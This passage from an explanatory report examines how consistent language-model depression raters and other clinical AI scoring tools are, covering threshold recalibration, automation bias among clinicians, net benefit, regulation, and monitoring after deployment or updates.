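The patients' averages differ by 4 points and the raters' by 8. Variance depends on squared differences, so the patients account for 4² ÷ (4² + 8²), or 20%, of the variance and the raters for 80%. Both raters scored patient B 4 points above patient A. If Rater 2 had instead given A 16 and B 12, the raters would also disagree about which patient was worse. That disagreement would be a separate source of variance, called an interaction between patient and rater.

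In the real data, model choice explained 30.0% of the variance and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Another 15.8% arose because the answer format shifted some models' scores more than others'. In the new interviews, model choice explained 26.2% and participants 13.0%.

A clinic uses one rater, and a large part of the variance due to the model is an offset that affects everyone equally and can be corrected, so a clinic's scores would not necessarily be mostly noise. The figures matter most when a clinic chooses or replaces a rater. They depend on which models Lin included. The smallest had about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its median rater flagged 99% of participants. Stronger models would probably differ less from one another.

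### Two raters with almost the same AUC

The two raters with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80, mentioned in the first section, used Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Both used the standard threshold of 10. Among 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom reach the threshold on the questionnaire, the results would be:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged | 16 | 29 |
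| Wrongly flagged | 8 | 51 |
| Missed | 14 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 97% |
| Specificity | 89% | 27% |

At least 56 of the 100 people would get a different result depending on which rater the clinic bought, but a clinic that compared only the AUCs would have no reason to expect this. The first rater would miss nearly half of the people with possible depression, and the second would send 51 people for an assessment that the questionnaire suggests they don't need.

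Lin chose this pair because it had the largest gap among models with similar AUCs. But among all raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, pairs with AUCs within 0.02 of each other still differed by a median of 28 percentage points in the share of people they flagged. The offset explained most of this difference. Near the middle of the range, a rater that scored people one point higher on average flagged about 13 more people in every 100.

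Two randomly chosen raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 gave opposite decisions for 40% of participants. Some of Lin's instructions were unusual, such as asking the model to role-play the participant, but among 44 raters that used only conventional choices (digits and one of the first two wordings), two randomly chosen raters gave opposite decisions for 31%.

### Small changes to the rater

Lin also changed one choice at a time and counted how many screening decisions changed:

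| Change | Median share of decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| A different model | 35% |
| Counting unmentioned symptoms as absent | 21% |
| Different software and a compressed copy of the same model | 21% |
| Reversing the meaning of the answer letters | 20% |
| Asking for a psychiatrist's rating | 7% |
| Automatic instead of manual transcripts | 5% |

Treating unmentioned symptoms as absent changes how someone is assessed, so it should affect the results, but reversing the letters should not. When A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by up to 85. Models also ranked people better using digits than letters, with a median AUC of 0.78 for digits, 0.71 for letters, and 0.66 for reversed letters.

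The software comparison used a copy of Qwen2.5 7B that stored its parameters less precisely and ran in a different program. Lin changed both at once, so the study can't show which change mattered more. The practical problem for a hospital is the same either way, because an engineer might make either change to save money without thinking of it as a clinical decision.

Commercial models can also be sensitive to such choices. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, 2026) tested how four models, three of them commercial, estimated the risk of psychiatric hospitalisation for 50 invented patients. The researchers started with 15 relevant facts about each patient and added up to 50 details of little or no medical relevance, such as eye colour and whether the patient liked chocolate. GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from their starting values as details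 were added, under all four sets of instructions. The details had no significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores under most instructions, but the size of the shifts depended on the instructions.

The instructions also differed in their rules for calculating the risk, so wording alone doesn't explain these effects. Because the patients were invented, the study measures how much the scores changed but not which were right.

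### Why consistent answers are not enough

A hospital without rated interviews of its own cannot rely on internal consistency to identify an accurate rater. Cronbach's alpha measures this consistency by how closely a person's item scores rise and fall together, with 1 as the maximum. The raters in Lin's study had a median alpha of 0.91, which many researchers would call excellent, but the correlation between alpha and AUC across raters was only 0.02. A model can give all eight symptoms similar scores based on one overall impression, and alpha will be high whether or not that impression is right.

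Agreement between differently worded instructions was more informative, correlating with AUC at 0.71. Lin tried using this agreement to choose the best configuration of each model without questionnaire data. In the new interviews, the chosen configuration beat a plain default, which used the questionnaire's own wording and digits, for only 5 of the 11 models. Rewording the instructions can therefore help a hospital reject a fragile rater, but it cannot replace testing the chosen rater on patients.

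### Recalibrating with 40 patients

Because offsets caused most of the disagreement, Lin tested whether a small local sample could correct them. In each of 200 random splits of the data, 40 participants' questionnaires served to discard raters with an AUC below 0.70 and to reset the thresholds of the rest. The remaining participants tested the result. Lin compared several ways of resetting the threshold:

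| Threshold | Two raters disagree | Accuracy | Median sensitivity | Median specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at 10 | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Flag the same share as the questionnaire | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Predict the questionnaire total by linear regression | 16% | 75% | 42% | 91% |
| Catch at least 80% of the positives among the 40 | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

Flagging the same share as the questionnaire halved the disagreement and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. In the new interviews, accuracy rose from 59% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 21%.

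This is a real improvement, but a program that flagged nobody would have classified 70% of the participants correctly. In a group of 100 people, 30 of them with possible depression, a recalibrated rater with the median sensitivity and specificity would find 17 of the 30 and wrongly flag 11 others. Linear regression produced the least disagreement between raters, partly because they then missed more of the same people. Before choosing a rule, a clinic has to decide how many missed cases it can accept.

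Recalibration also can't make raters agree on which people to flag, because it moves the threshold without changing how each rater ranks people. When Lin had both raters in a pair select 30% of participants, matching the share who screened positive, the raters still disagreed on 18% of participants. In a clinic with 30 appointments for every 100 people, switching raters would change about nine of the 30 names on the list.

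Combining raters helped somewhat. When Lin excluded people on whom fewer than 80% of the recalibrated raters agreed, the majority decision was right for 86% of those who remained. But this excluded almost half of the people with a positive questionnaire and only about a fifth of the others, and the majority decision still missed 44% of the positives who remained.

Forty patients are enough to adjust a threshold but too few to test it. At 30% prevalence, only about 12 of them would be positive. If the rater identified 10 of the 12, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 55% to 95%. A clinic would need about 60 positive patients, or roughly 200 in all, to estimate a sensitivity of around 80% to within 10 percentage points.

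Calibrations from one set of interviews transferred to a second set with mixed results. Subtracting each rater's average error on the first set from its scores on the second overcorrected, lowering the median share of participants flagged from 51% to 23%, although 34% were positive. Thresholds chosen to match the share of positives in the first set did better, flagging a median of 37% with 72% sensitivity. The most accurate rater on the first set, which used Qwen2.5 14B, still had an accuracy of 79% and a sensitivity of 83% on the second. Both sets came from one laboratory, so a hospital with different patients and interviewers can't assume its calibration would transfer this well.

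### How far Lin's results apply

The data licences required Lin to process the interviews locally, which limited the study to open models of up to 21 billion parameters. The models also had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. The strongest models available in December 2026 may behave quite differently. Larger models in the study ranked people better (rank correlation 0.82 between size and AUC), but their scores were no better calibrated. Most of the models that Vail and colleagues tested were much larger, but their scores for the same anxiety interviews still differed greatly, so scale alone probably doesn't remove offsets. The size of the offsets in the newest models is unknown.

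The self-report questionnaire is a weaker reference than a clinical diagnosis. People can understate their symptoms, and a rater that detected depression in someone who denied it would be marked wrong. This affects every accuracy figure in the study, including those for the repair, but not the disagreement between raters, which doesn't depend on the right answer.

No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the study can't show that language models are less reliable than clinicians. Two psychiatrists working only from the text might also disagree about many of these people. The recalibration analyses were exploratory because Lin added them after seeing the main results.

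### Requirements that carry over and requirements that need adapting

A general-purpose model needs a **stated use** just as a specialized program does, such as "screening English-speaking adults for possible depression from a recorded intake interview, with a clinician contacting everyone flagged". But people can ignore the stated use more easily with a general-purpose model, because it will return a score for almost any text, whereas a finger-tapping program can't assess a depression interview. The developer therefore has to restrict what users can enter and ask.

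The reference standard also needs the same blinded, independent raters and the same account of how much they disagree. It is harder to be sure that the test material is new to the model, because companies rarely disclose all their training data, which may include public sets of rated interviews. A hospital's own unpublished recordings are safer test material.

The pass mark needs adapting because creating another rater is so easy. A team can try 50 prompts in an afternoon, and luck will probably inflate the best one's score. The team should choose its rater on one group of patients and test it once on another. As with movement scores, the pass mark should cover the offset and the decisions at the threshold, and compare the rater with whoever it will replace. In Lin's study, 540 raters passed an AUC of 0.70. Only 75 also had a sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.70, and pairs of those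 75 disagreed on 12% of participants, compared with 40% for pairs of the 540. Lin selected and compared the raters on the same people, so disagreement about new patients could be higher. Lin recommends publishing how often several reasonable configurations disagree, which would show readers how much the result depends on the one chosen.

Subgroup testing has to cover language as well as age, sex and ethnicity. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 30 medical cases in English and Polish. Qwen2.5 72B scored 6.7 points lower in Polish on a 24-point scale. GPT-5's average scores were almost identical in the two languages, though the interval around the difference extended about two points either way. These results are for diagnosis, so a hospital in Poland that wanted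 to use a model to rate symptoms would still have to test it on that task in Polish.

Lin found a related problem when comparing women and men. Their own reports of depression did not differ significantly, but 14% of the raters produced a significant difference. A researcher using one of those raters might have published a sex difference that came from the software.

Developers should also include people with conditions similar to the one being assessed in their tests. Among Lin's participants below the depression threshold, those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress were flagged more often than their depression scores predicted. Talkative people were also flagged more often than others with the same depression score. Scores on the depression and post-traumatic stress questionnaires had a correlation of 0.84, so these data can't show whether the raters can tell the two conditions apart.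 A study of that question would need enough people who have only one of the conditions.

### Measuring change with a model that may itself change

Suppose a patient scores 9 in March and 12 in September. If the hospital switched models in between, and the new one scores people 3 points higher, the patient may not have changed. A validation team would need the same kinds of evidence as for SV95C, from stable patients interviewed twice and from patients who improve or get worse. The same fixed rater would have to score every interview. Most of the evidence so far is about single interviews, and one of Lin's open questions is how large configuration effects are compared with treatment effects.

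A drug trial can avoid part of the problem by keeping every recording and having one rater score them all at the end, in random order. A clinic can't wait that long, but if it has to change raters, it can have the new rater rescore the patient's earlier interviews before comparing them with the latest interview. Both approaches require permission to store the recordings.

**A locked version** is the hardest requirement to meet. The developer of AIM-NASH controlled the software and could freeze it. A hospital can do the same with an open model by keeping a copy of the model and everything that runs it. With a commercial model on a vendor's servers, the hospital can't inspect what is running. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) records each model's identifier and release date, the interface version and the months of use, but still warns that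 undocumented updates could change the models' behaviour.

A contract can require the vendor to keep a named version available and give notice of changes. The hospital can also check for unannounced changes by regularly rescoring a stored set of interviews. Neither measure helps once the vendor retires the model. The replacement needs to be validated as a new rater, though this may be quicker because the hospital already has interviews with reference ratings. The hospital should keep some of those interviews out of any prompt writing or recalibration, because testing the replacement on interviews used to adjust it would make it look more accurate than it is.

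### Device law and general-purpose models

US law regulates products by their intended use. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's position is that it regulates medical devices, not generative AI as such. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), for a November 2025 meeting about generative AI in mental health, defined the relevant devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. A company that sells a language model set up to screen for depression would therefore probably be selling a device. The developer of the underlying model may not be, even if some doctors paste transcripts into its chatbot.

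A rater that works from text is more likely to meet the first condition of the US exemption for decision-support software than one that works from video. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the January 2026 guidance describes signal acquisition systems as measuring continuously, nearly continuously or as a stream. A written transcript doesn't obviously fit that description. But the exemption also requires that a health professional can review the basis for a recommendation, and a score of 14 alone doesn't show its basis. Quotations from the interview would help, but a clinician who has to reread the interview to check them saves little time.

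On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It proposes evaluating the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, rather than the underlying model alone. Lin's results support the same principle. The law firm WSGR explains that prompts, safeguards, workflow and the user interface can all affect performance, so test results for the underlying model are unlikely to be enough.

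The paper bases risk on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A score that a psychiatrist considers alongside a full examination would be less risky than software that tells a patient whether to seek emergency care. The proposed tests include repeating runs, rewording and reordering inputs, and measuring performance across dialects and levels of literacy. The developer would then confirm the results in clinical use, for example through "shadow deployment", in which the software scores real patients but nobody acts on the scores.

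The FDA is considering plans, agreed in advance, that would let a manufacturer make certain updates without a new submission when outside vendors change their models, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Model developers could also give the agency confidential information that device companies could cite in their applications. Sharing this information would be voluntary, and the device company would still have to evaluate its own product, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

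None of this is binding. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set expectations for evidence. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, companies and health care providers had submitted hundreds of comments by early November 2026. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

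Companies can still seek authorisation under existing rules. *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025), by the law firm Venable, reports that the FDA had not approved any generative AI tool for mental health as of December 2025. In June 2026, the company UpDoc announced clearance of what it calls the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. That design limits how much a change in the language model can affect the clinical decision.

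EU and UK device laws also start from the manufacturer's intended purpose. In the EU, a language-model rater sold to guide treatment would fall under the same rules as movement-scoring software. A manufacturer that uses a general-purpose model as a component must still provide clinical evidence for the finished product.

### Should broadly capable models need less testing?

Some researchers propose assessing medical AI more as countries assess doctors, through examinations, supervised practice and periodic review. These methods don't require testing a doctor on every possible patient. The FDA's paper makes a similar point about generative AI, which may have too many possible inputs and outputs for conventional testing, according to RAPS.

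Some evidence suggests that more capable models are less fragile. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were less sensitive to small changes in wording, and GPT-5 did about equally well in English and Polish. Long studies also have a practical drawback, since the vendor may retire the model before the study ends. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance and so has a commercial interest, argues for gathering much of the evidence after a product's launch instead of before it. Where patients would otherwise wait months for any assessment, even a mediocre screening tool might help.

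A medical licence doesn't make someone a reliable rater, as the disagreements among trained clinicians showed, and this weakens the comparison with doctors. It would be odd to hold software to a lower standard than the clinicians it replaces.

The argument about endless inputs applies mainly to open-ended medical chatbots. A depression rater receives one kind of interview and returns a number from 0 to 24, so a hospital can test it in much the same way as any other rater. The right threshold for a particular clinic depends on its patients, its interviews and how many missed cases it will accept, so a model's general ability isn't enough to set it.

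Relying on evidence collected after launch is risky for screening, because people the software misses may never get another assessment. The clinic won't learn how many it is missing unless it also examines some people with low scores. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed evidence from after launch to resolve some uncertainty, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz also criticises the discussion paper for not explaining how developers should set acceptance criteria for products whose outputs vary.

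A model's general ability is a good reason to try it first, and lighter testing is reasonable when a clinician will reassess every patient regardless of score. If the score decides who gets an assessment, a test on about 200 local patients is a modest requirement. The hospital would be testing its own rater and threshold on the kind of people it will have to treat or turn away.

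## Testing the clinical decision and rechecking after changes

A hospital that has tested its rater on local patients knows how often the scores are right, but not yet whether doctors who see them make better decisions.

Suppose 20 of 100 patients need a change of treatment. Clinicians working alone identify 18 of them and wrongly flag 20 of the other 80, so they are right about 78 patients. The software identifies 14 and wrongly flags six, so it is right about 88. If the clinicians start following the software, their accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but four more patients go without the change of treatment they need.

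Doctors may also ignore a score that is right or follow one that is wrong. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which a language model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher on written cases than physicians using conventional resources. Physicians with access to the model scored 76%, against 74% for those without it. Older software for detecting breast cancer apparently made detection worse. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites population-scale results in which the AUC was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it.

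Even a correct score can prompt a treatment that doesn't help. A sensor may detect slowness that the patient hasn't noticed, and raising the levodopa dose in response could cause dyskinesia without making daily life easier.

### From silent running to a randomised trial

The cheapest first study is a silent run, or shadow deployment, in which clinicians can't see the scores. The team learns how many recordings the software can't score and how many extra appointments its flags would create. A clinic that bought the depression rater, which flags 80 of every 100 people, would discover the excess of flags before booking anyone. Later diagnoses are also a fairer reference for checking the scores, because the scores can't have influenced them. The team should decide beforehand what to do if a hidden result suggests an emergency.

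A silent run can't show how clinicians will respond to the score, so the next study compares their judgements with and without it. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for a tool that uses voice recordings to assign hoarse patients to one of seven categories before a doctor examines the larynx with a scope. The categories include healthy, benign growths, and precancerous or malignant lesions.

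Thirty-two clinicians each categorised 25 patients from the recordings and basic information. One to two weeks later they saw the same cases again, with their own first answers and a card showing the software's category and reasoning. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. They corrected 99 wrong answers but also changed 43 correct answers to wrong ones.

Every clinician saw the cases twice, so some of the gain in accuracy could come from the second look. But accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points when the card was right and fell by 8.7 when it was wrong, which suggests the clinicians were responding to the card. Those figures also imply the card was right in about two-thirds of the assessments, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had accepted it every time. A stronger design would randomly assign half the clinicians to reconsider their answers without a card.

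Most encouragingly, clinicians identified 75.0% of precancerous or malignant lesions, up from 53.9%. But the study didn't measure whether they would have examined or referred those patients sooner, or whether any patient would have been better off.

Testing a clinical decision based on an AI assessment takes a trial that measures patient outcomes. Ideally, software scores everyone, doctors see the scores in only one randomly chosen group, and assessors who don't know which group each patient is in measure how patients are doing months later. *A blinded, controlled trial of objective measurement in Parkinson's disease* (Woodrow, Horne and colleagues, 2020) came close to this design. Patients wore a wrist sensor for six days before each visit, and software scored their slowness and dyskinesia every two minutes. Doctors at half of the 12 clinics saw a report of the results, while those at the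 other clinics treated patients as usual.

The reports changed treatment. When a patient's sensor scores were within the target range, doctors without the report still changed treatment in 52% of cases, compared with 17% for doctors who had it. When the scores were outside the range, doctors without the report left treatment unchanged for 30% of patients, compared with 12% for doctors who had it.

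| Average improvement | Doctors saw the report | Doctors didn't | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MDS-UPDRS (main outcome) | 8.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 (0.6 to 8.4) |
| Part III, motor examination | 5.6 | 1.5 | 4.1 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Quality-of-life questionnaire | 5.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 (−2.6 to 3.6) |

For the main outcome, Woodrow and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07, which doesn't fit an interval that excludes zero. The direct comparison between groups in the table is stronger evidence than the result they emphasise, that scores improved significantly in one group and not in the other. Patients moved better when their doctors had the report, but quality of life improved by about the same amount in both groups.

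The cause of the better movement is uncertain because the study wasn't randomised. Patients went to the nearest clinic, and doctors saw the report only at clinics that already used the sensor a lot. Those doctors also had an extra day of training and saw their patients more often. The analysis excludes 46 of the 200 enrolled patients because they withdrew.

A repeat of this trial should randomise whole clinics, because a doctor who has learned from the reports would still have that knowledge when treating patients in the control group. Randomising clinics requires more patients. If differences between clinics accounted for 5% of the variance in outcomes, the 154 patients who finished this study would provide about as much information as 97 patients whose outcomes were independent of one another.

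### Clinician review as a safeguard

Having a clinician check the scores may not do much to limit harm from wrong ones, though developers often argue that it will. With AIM-NASH, the pathologists' review barely changed agreement with the panel. Several experiments have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and disregard contrary evidence.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The "AI" was simulated and was wrong unusually often, so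 these figures don't predict error rates in a real clinic, but they show that experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong suggestions.

Numerical scores let clinicians compromise between their own judgement and the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, an expert abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

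Researchers describe how far people move towards advice with this ratio:

*Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, which corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.5.

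Giving the software's score and the expert's own judgment equal weight would be sensible if the two were equally accurate and made unrelated errors. It works badly when the software consistently scores too high or too low. Suppose software scores everyone 8 points too high on Part III, and a neurologist who would have given a patient 32 sees a score of 40. If the neurologist weights the two equally, the final score is 36. The review has halved the error, but the patient still crosses the treatment threshold of 35 and gets the wrong decision.

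Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of those nine used paid online participants who had little reason to check the output, and the evidence for the bias was weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could easily miss a few decisions that the chatbot changed.

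One popular remedy is to have clinicians record their own rating before they see the software's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 physicians to see a language model's opinion either before or after forming their own. Physicians scored 85% on written cases when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second. The interval around the 3-point difference runs from −1.7 to 7.6, so neither order was clearly better overall. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

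This trial provides little evidence on whether physicians can catch the model's errors. The model alone scored 87%, against 75% for physicians' unaided first answers, so following it was usually a good idea. The model's opinions also seemed to shift towards the physicians' answers when it received those first, despite instructions to work independently. A clinic that wants two independent ratings should therefore keep the clinician's score out of the software's input as well.

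Having clinicians rate each case before they see the software's answer doesn't prevent over-reliance. Clinicians in the voice study rated first and still abandoned 43 of their 398 correct answers (11%). But rating first does leave a record of their initial judgments, which lets a clinic see such reversals and gives it data for monitoring. A clinic can also test its reviewers in a training session by giving them stored recordings with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they correct.

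*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding uncertain results limited the harm from wrong output but led to more false negatives.

### Net benefit and the cost of a false alarm

Accuracy counts a missed patient and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely how a clinic sees them. Net benefit weights them according to the clinic's own priorities. The clinic first chooses a risk threshold, the lowest probability of disease at which it would want to assess someone further. At a threshold of 10%, it is willing to assess ten people to find one who has the condition. The nine unnecessary assessments then cost as much as the one correct assessment is worth, so each false positive counts as one-ninth of a true positive. In general:

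*Net benefit = (true positives ÷ people tested) − (false positives ÷ people tested) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)*

The formula can be applied to the two depression raters in Lin's study that had almost the same AUC. Of every 100 people, 30 reach the questionnaire's cut-off for possible depression.

| Policy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
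| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 8 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 29 | 51 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Flag everyone | 30 | 70 | 0.22 | 0 |

For Mistral at 10%, the calculation is 0.29 − 0.51 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 0.23. If assessments are cheap and missing someone is serious, Mistral is the better rater, but it barely improves on assessing everyone. The gain of about 0.01 equals finding one more person per 100 with no extra false alarms, and a clinic might reasonably decide the software isn't worth buying for that. If false alarms are serious enough to justify a 30% threshold, Qwen is clearly better.

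The best policy changes at the thresholds where two policies tie. Assessing everyone is best below a threshold of about 5%, Mistral is best from there to 23%, Qwen is best from 23% to 67%, and flagging nobody is best above that.

In the example at the start of this section, following the software loses four true positives and avoids 14 false positives. By the same method, the clinicians do better alone if the threshold is below about 22%.

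It also suggests that Hou and colleagues gave their clinicians the less useful output. The card left out their software's separate cancer alert. Among 195 test patients, the alert caught 30 of the 35 precancerous or malignant lesions with 33 false alarms, while the category on the card caught 26 with 24 false alarms. Catching four more lesions is worth nine more false alarms if the probability at which a doctor would investigate is below 31%, and few doctors would require a higher probability before looking for cancer.

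Prevalence also affects which model has the higher net benefit. If only 10% of people had possible depression, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, Qwen's net benefit at the 10% threshold would be 0.04 and Mistral's 0.02. The ranking would reverse even though the clinic's priorities hadn't changed. A clinic should use its own prevalence and calculate net benefit over the range of thresholds that its clinicians and patients consider reasonable. The calculation assumes that everyone the software flags gets an assessment, so it can't replace a study of what clinicians do with the flags.

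### Monitoring a rater in use

A tool that helped patients in a trial can get worse when the clinic later buys new phones or starts seeing different patients. To detect this, the clinic can have a clinician rate a random sample of patients each month without seeing the software's scores. The sample has to be random because rechecking only suspicious scores would miss errors that look plausible.

Suppose the differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the clinic double-rates 50 patients a month. The standard error of the average difference is 6 ÷ √50, or 0.85 points, so the clinic can estimate the average difference to within about 1.7 points either way (1.96 × 0.85) with 95% confidence.

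It would be a mistake to stop using the software every time the monthly average moves by more than 1.7 points. Chance alone would cause this in 5% of months, and the clinic would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A more practical plan sets two limits around the offset found at validation:

- If the average moves by more than 1.7 points, the clinic checks for an obvious cause and double-rates another 50 patients.
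- If it moves by more than 2.5 points, the clinic stops using the scores for decisions until it has found the cause.

Chance alone would trigger the stop about once in 30 years. If the offset shifted by 3 points, the clinic would have about a 70% chance of stopping in the first month and a 90% chance by the end of the second. A clinic where a 2-point shift would harm patients needs a larger sample. It should also watch the scatter, because errors can grow in both directions while the average stays the same.

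Checking subgroups takes longer. With ten patients a month from one group, a clinic can estimate that group's offset only to within 3.7 points, but pooling six months of data narrows this to 1.5. For a screening tool, the sample also has to include people the software didn't flag. If 2% of them have the condition, a sample of 50 contains only one missed case on average, so a small clinic may need years to estimate how many cases the software misses.

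When the software's scores and the clinicians' scores move apart, the clinicians' scoring may have changed. Having both rescore a fixed set of old recordings helps identify the cause. If the software now scores the recordings differently, it has changed, and if the clinicians do, their standards have drifted. If neither has changed, the cause is probably the new patients or the way staff record them.

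Using a tool can also change its users. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes software that checks doctors' decisions during real visits. The share of visits in which its first check raised a serious warning fell from 45% to 35% among doctors who could see the warnings, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't. The doctors who saw the warnings may have become better doctors or learned how to avoid triggering them, and we can't tell which from the number of warnings alone.

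### Rechecking after an update

Some changes are known in advance, and the clinic can test them before they affect anyone. The right test depends on what has changed:

| Change | Test before use |
|---|---|
| New software version or model | Run the old and new versions on the same stored recordings |
| New phone, camera or sensor | Record the same patients with both devices on the same day |
| New instructions for a language model | Score interviews that nobody used to write the instructions |
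| New kind of patient | Collect and double-rate a new local sample |

Comparing two versions on the same recordings needs fewer recordings because differences between patients cancel out. If the differences between the versions' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, 50 recordings are enough to estimate the average change to within 0.6 points. The clinic should also count how many treatment decisions change. Stored recordings can't reveal a problem with a new camera because they were made with the old one.

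The FDA's August 2026 paper advises drug trial sponsors to make sure that a tool remains fit for purpose after any update, including an update to the phone's operating system. If the update might affect the measure, the agency suggests validating it again, with either stored data or a new study. An update halfway through a trial can create a false change from baseline in every patient, and it can bias the comparison between groups if more patients in one group have their last visit after the update. Rescoring every recording with one version at the end of the trial avoids the problem, but sponsors can't do this if the sensor stores only finished scores.

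Once a device is on the US market, the manufacturer generally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid repeated submissions by getting a "predetermined change control plan" authorised along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 version retains:

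- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks

A company that scores finger tapping might plan to retrain its model on more patients with severe disease. The protocol could require that agreement with a blinded panel doesn't fall and that the offset stays within 1 point at every test site. If the retrained model meets both criteria, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. If the model fails, releasing it anyway would depart from the plan, and the FDA could treat the device as illegal to sell. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover will probably need a new submission.

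The FDA also recommends that the label include a statement that the device has such a plan, what has changed and how well the current version performs. Clinics need that information because an update that improves the software in general can make it worse for them. Suppose the software scores a clinic's patients 4 points too high, so the clinic subtracts 4 from every result. If the manufacturer then corrects the error in an authorised update, the clinic's scores will be 4 points too low until someone removes the adjustment.
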